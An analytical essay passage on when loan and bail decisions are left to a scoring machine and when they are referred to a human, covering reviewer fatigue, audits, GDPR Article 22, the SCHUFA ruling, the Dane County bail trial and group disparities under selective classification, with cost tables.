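A lender can adjust its thresholds as its officers tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds a decline in accuracy into the referral rule, and cites a study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. If loan officers tired at the same rate, m would rise from 0.22 to 0.34 and the band would shrink from 0.042–0.243 to 0.050–0.177 by the end of the session. The lender could narrow the band during the day or schedule a break.

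To do this, the lender has to know m. It can measure m by mixing seeded test cases, which are old files with known outcomes, into the officer's pile. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and in some countries screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest using their own procedure to audit radiologists. Among 20 seeded bad files, an officer with m = 0.2 would pass four on average and one with m = 0.5 would pass ten, so even a small test would usually reveal a change that large. However, someone once approved every one of the lender's known defaulters. They probably look safer than the average bad applicant, so the test would make officers seem worse than they are.

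Seeding may also improve attention. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T that was present in 10% of 250 searches. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 searches with feedback. Some students got added searches that all contained a T and were spread throughout the task, while others got them in one block, with a T in half. Both versions worked, with hardly any false alarms. Seeding seems to work by making targets feel more common, and it mainly helped students find targets that resembled the seeded ones. Seeding old kinds of fraud may therefore do little to help an officer notice a new kind. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tested earlier, the only one that helped was short bursts of searches with common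 targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.

A lender can run random audits without knowing what to seed. A second officer rereads a random sample of decided files without seeing the first decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends auditing decisions afterward, rotating people between tasks, keeping reviewers separate from those who benefit from an approval, and dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

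The lender also loses money when it sends officers a few random files from outside the band to keep its estimates up to date. At a score of 0.02, each such review loses about $150 on average, so ten a day would cost about $1,500.

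## Should a machine be allowed to refuse on its own?

Even with alert reviewers, a three-level rule turns some people away without anyone reading their file. Some people think only approval should be automatic. Under a pass-or-refer rule, the machine passes low-risk cases and a person decides all the others. This is also a two-level rule, but its second level is referral instead of refusal. The American mortgage scorecard and the Spanish screening trial work this way.

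Under pass-or-refer, the lender can keep the lower edge of its middle band, 0.041, as the threshold, but the officer must also read the files above 0.259. At a score of 0.5, reviewing a file costs the lender $650 more than refusing it automatically, or $65,000 for 100 applicants. In return, 45 of the 50 good borrowers among them get a loan, at a cost of about $1,400 per good borrower. Supporters of pass-or-refer think this is worth paying because of people's rights, the lack of evidence about refused applicants, and unequal effects on different groups.

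### A right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also provide safeguards.

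A lender can therefore refuse people automatically if an exception applies and the safeguards are in place. Article 22 can also apply to approvals, because approving a loan has legal effects too. A lender that adopts pass-or-refer may therefore still need an exception for its automatic approvals.

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, applied Article 22 to credit scores in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

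The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection, because the scoring company would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank usually couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the company had calculated it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

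### Whether a signature is enough

The ruling makes it risky to rely on an officer who signs whatever the score suggests. But it concerned a score from an outside company, so a lender with its own model is in a slightly different position. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders depended on the score. The ruling doesn't specify how often a person must depart from a score before the decision counts as their own.

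A careful officer will refuse many high-risk applicants, so frequent agreement with the machine doesn't prove that an officer is copying it. The lender can instead compare the officer's decisions with those a real review should produce. With the error rates in the running example, a careful officer would approve 55 of 100 applicants at a score of 0.5 and 27 of 100 at 0.9. An officer who approves one in 100 at both scores is probably copying the machine.

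Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions as long as the institution tells people about them and lets them make representations, have a person intervene and contest the result. A British lender may therefore refuse people automatically and review the cases of those who object. A token human signature wouldn't free the lender from these duties, because the Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

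Reviewing refusals only on request can be better for the lender than reviewing them all. Suppose the machine refuses the 100 applicants at 0.5, and 20 of the 50 good applicants and 5 of the 50 bad ones appeal. Only a fifth of those who appeal would default. At that risk, review saves the lender $160 a file, whereas reviewing all 100 would lose $650 a file. This works only if good applicants are more likely to appeal than bad ones. It also does nothing for people who don't know they can appeal or don't have the time, which is a serious weakness if the right to a human decision is supposed to protect everyone.

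The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most systems that score consumers' creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, so a lender could comply while refusing some applicants automatically. Oversight would hardly be effective, though, if the officer responsible had no time to read files or no authority to overrule the machine.

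Both EU laws were being revised in 2026. The high-risk rules in the AI Act were originally due to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on a new timetable for them in May. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval in June.

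Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council draft appeared to have dropped the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed on its position in October, but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the institutions agree on a new text.

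### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

A second argument for pass-or-refer is that an institution can't tell from its ordinary records whether its automatic refusals are correct. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A model that greatly overestimates the risk of some applicants could refuse them for years without the errors appearing in those records.

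Sending these applicants to an officer helps, but the results are easy to misread. Of 100 applicants with an accurate score of 0.3, the officer would approve 63 good applicants and 6 bad ones, so 8.7% of those approved would default. A lender that compared this figure with the score of 0.3 would wrongly conclude that the model was much too harsh. The default rate is lower because the officer turned down most of the applicants who would have defaulted.

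Random referral can provide the same evidence with far fewer reviews. The lender sends the officer a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and compares the result with refusing them all. For the 100 applicants at 0.3, the 63 good loans earn $63,000, the 6 defaults lose $54,000 and the reviews cost $20,000, so referral loses $11,000. The other 31 get no loan under either policy, so not knowing whether they would have repaid doesn't affect the comparison.

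Random referral is better for checking clear refusals than for finding the exact upper threshold, because a few defaults can change the total a lot. At a score of 0.3, the lender would need about 1,800 referrals to distinguish a loss of $110 a file from chance (two standard errors). At 0.5, where the loss is $650 a file, it would need only about 80. To check the scores themselves, the lender would have to approve some applicants at random without a review, and each of these approvals at 0.3 would cost an average of $2,000 more than a refusal.

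### Comparing the judge, the algorithm and both together

The same problem arises with bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2025) avoided part of it by using the Dane County trial, in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in a random half of the cases. The judge could require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, with no deposit. A false refusal here is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, and a false pass is a signature bond for someone who goes on to offend.

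Their method relies on the random assignment. The two halves should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the judge releases 60 such people without the recommendation and 63 with it. The recommendation must then have prevented three needless cash bail decisions per 100 cases, even though no one can identify the people concerned. In symbols,

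change in false refusals = −(change in correct releases).

The court can observe correct releases and false passes, so it can calculate how the recommendation changes the number of false passes and false refusals. It still can't calculate the total number of false refusals in either half.

That comparison is harder because the algorithm never decided a case alone. A longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues lists the number of cases in each combination.

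| Judge's decision and algorithm's recommendation | Judge hadn't seen the recommendation | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released, algorithm recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail, algorithm recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Replacing the judge with the algorithm changes nothing when the two agree. In the 195 cases where the judge was more lenient, the person's later behaviour shows whether the judge or the algorithm was right. The answer is unknown only in the 89 cases where the judge was harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst possible results for the algorithm. Random assignment narrows this range because it lets them use outcomes from both halves.

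The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but was not significantly more accurate. Deciding alone, the algorithm would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The difference in false passes was generally too small to distinguish from chance. For new offences of any kind, the results clearly favour the judge if a needless cash bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an offence. At lower ratios, down to 0.01, the results don't clearly favour either.

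These results support keeping a person in charge of refusals in this court. However, they come from interim data in one county, and the algorithm was a simple formula based on age and criminal history. The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. Neither result is much evidence about how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

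Elsewhere, a risk tool has made decisions less harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which a simple tool, combined with phone reminders for defendants, raised the share released without a deposit from 14% to 60%. The share who missed court did not change significantly. A machine may therefore refuse more or fewer people than the person it replaces, and the institution has to measure which.

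### Groups with different middle bands

A third argument is that automatic decisions can be much less accurate for some groups than for others, even if the machine decides only the cases it is confident about. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy in all five. But the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and sometimes its accuracy fell.

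In one test, the machine judged how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In another test, the machine identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and its accuracy for the worst group fell as it abstained more.

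This happens when the machine relies on a clue that misleads it about one group. Many patients with fluid around a lung have a chest tube to drain it, so a machine can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, including those no doctor has diagnosed yet. Abstention removes uncertain answers but leaves these confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved that, for confidence scores with a certain symmetric shape, abstaining more lowers a group's accuracy whenever the machine was wrong on more than half of that group before any abstention.

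Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all groups. But this method requires the developer to know each training case's group.

Pass-or-refer would not protect the patients in the X-ray example, because the machine's mistake is to pass them. It would help people whom a machine wrongly refuses with high confidence. The bail study gives more recent evidence of this pattern. The algorithm alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge for non-white arrestees, while the comparison for white arrestees was unclear.

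The machine can also refer one group more often than another, even when its scores are calibrated for both. Suppose the lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and 10% of each group would default. Applicants in group A have long credit histories, so the model can distinguish between them. It scores 800 of them at 0.02, 100 at 0.14 and 100 at 0.70. Group B has short histories, so the model scores 200 at 0.02 and the other 800 at 0.12. With a middle band from 0.041 to 0.259, the machine refers 10% of group A and 80% of group B.

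| Rule | Good applicants refused in group A | Good applicants refused in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides everyone, threshold 0.1 | 12.9% | 78.2% |
| Three levels | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| Pass or refer | 1.3% | 7.8% |

Group B's applicants wait for an officer far more often than group A's, and its good applicants are more likely to be refused under every rule. But the middle band helps group B a lot, because a single threshold would refuse most of the group. Banning automatic refusal then helps only group A, which widens the gap between the groups. This assumes that the officer is equally accurate with both. A lender that wants to treat group B better should look for more information about its applicants, such as their rent payments.

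### Putting a price on refusal instead of banning it

Supporters of automatic refusal can point out that referral also harms people. In the earlier example, 300 of the day's applicants fell in the middle band and the officers could read only 120 files. If another 100 applicants score above the band and the lender can't refuse them automatically, 400 people need a review. The lender can make them wait or pass more of them automatically. If it passes more, it should keep the officers for the riskiest files, where a wrong pass costs the lender the most. The officers would then read all 100 files above the band and only 20 from within it, with no time for applicants near 0.1, for whom a review does the most good.

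A long wait can be worse for an applicant than a quick refusal that leaves time to try another lender. Officers also differ. If one turns down 10% of good applicants and another 30%, the outcome depends partly on who opens the file. A machine at least gives the same answer to the same file, and the lender can check its past decisions far more easily than an officer's reasons.

The cost formula already offers a way to protect applicants from automatic refusal. The lender's $1,000 cost for a false refusal covers its lost profit but not the harm to the applicant, who may lose a home or a business. Adding that harm moves the upper edge of the band. In the table, a default still costs $9,000 and the officer is the same as before.

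| Cost of a false refusal | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.041 | 0.259 |
| $3,000 | 0.067 | 0.556 |
| $5,000 | 0.091 | 0.683 |
| $9,000 | 0.136 | 0.798 |
| $20,000 | 0.239 | 0.899 |

At $5,000, the machine refuses only people whose chance of default is above about two in three. If nobody scores above this upper edge, the three-level rule becomes pass-or-refer even without a ban on machine refusals. The lower edge rises too, so the machine passes more people on its own.

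This doesn't answer someone who believes that people are owed a human decision whatever the result. With this officer, the upper edge approaches 1 as false refusals are given more weight, but no finite weight makes it reach 1. A regulator who wants a person behind every refusal therefore has to require it directly. That requirement is easier to justify for bail, where a false refusal can put someone in jail, than for a small loan that the applicant could get from another lender. For small loans, it seems reasonable to compromise by allowing automatic refusals, with an easy appeal process and regular random referrals to check the machine.
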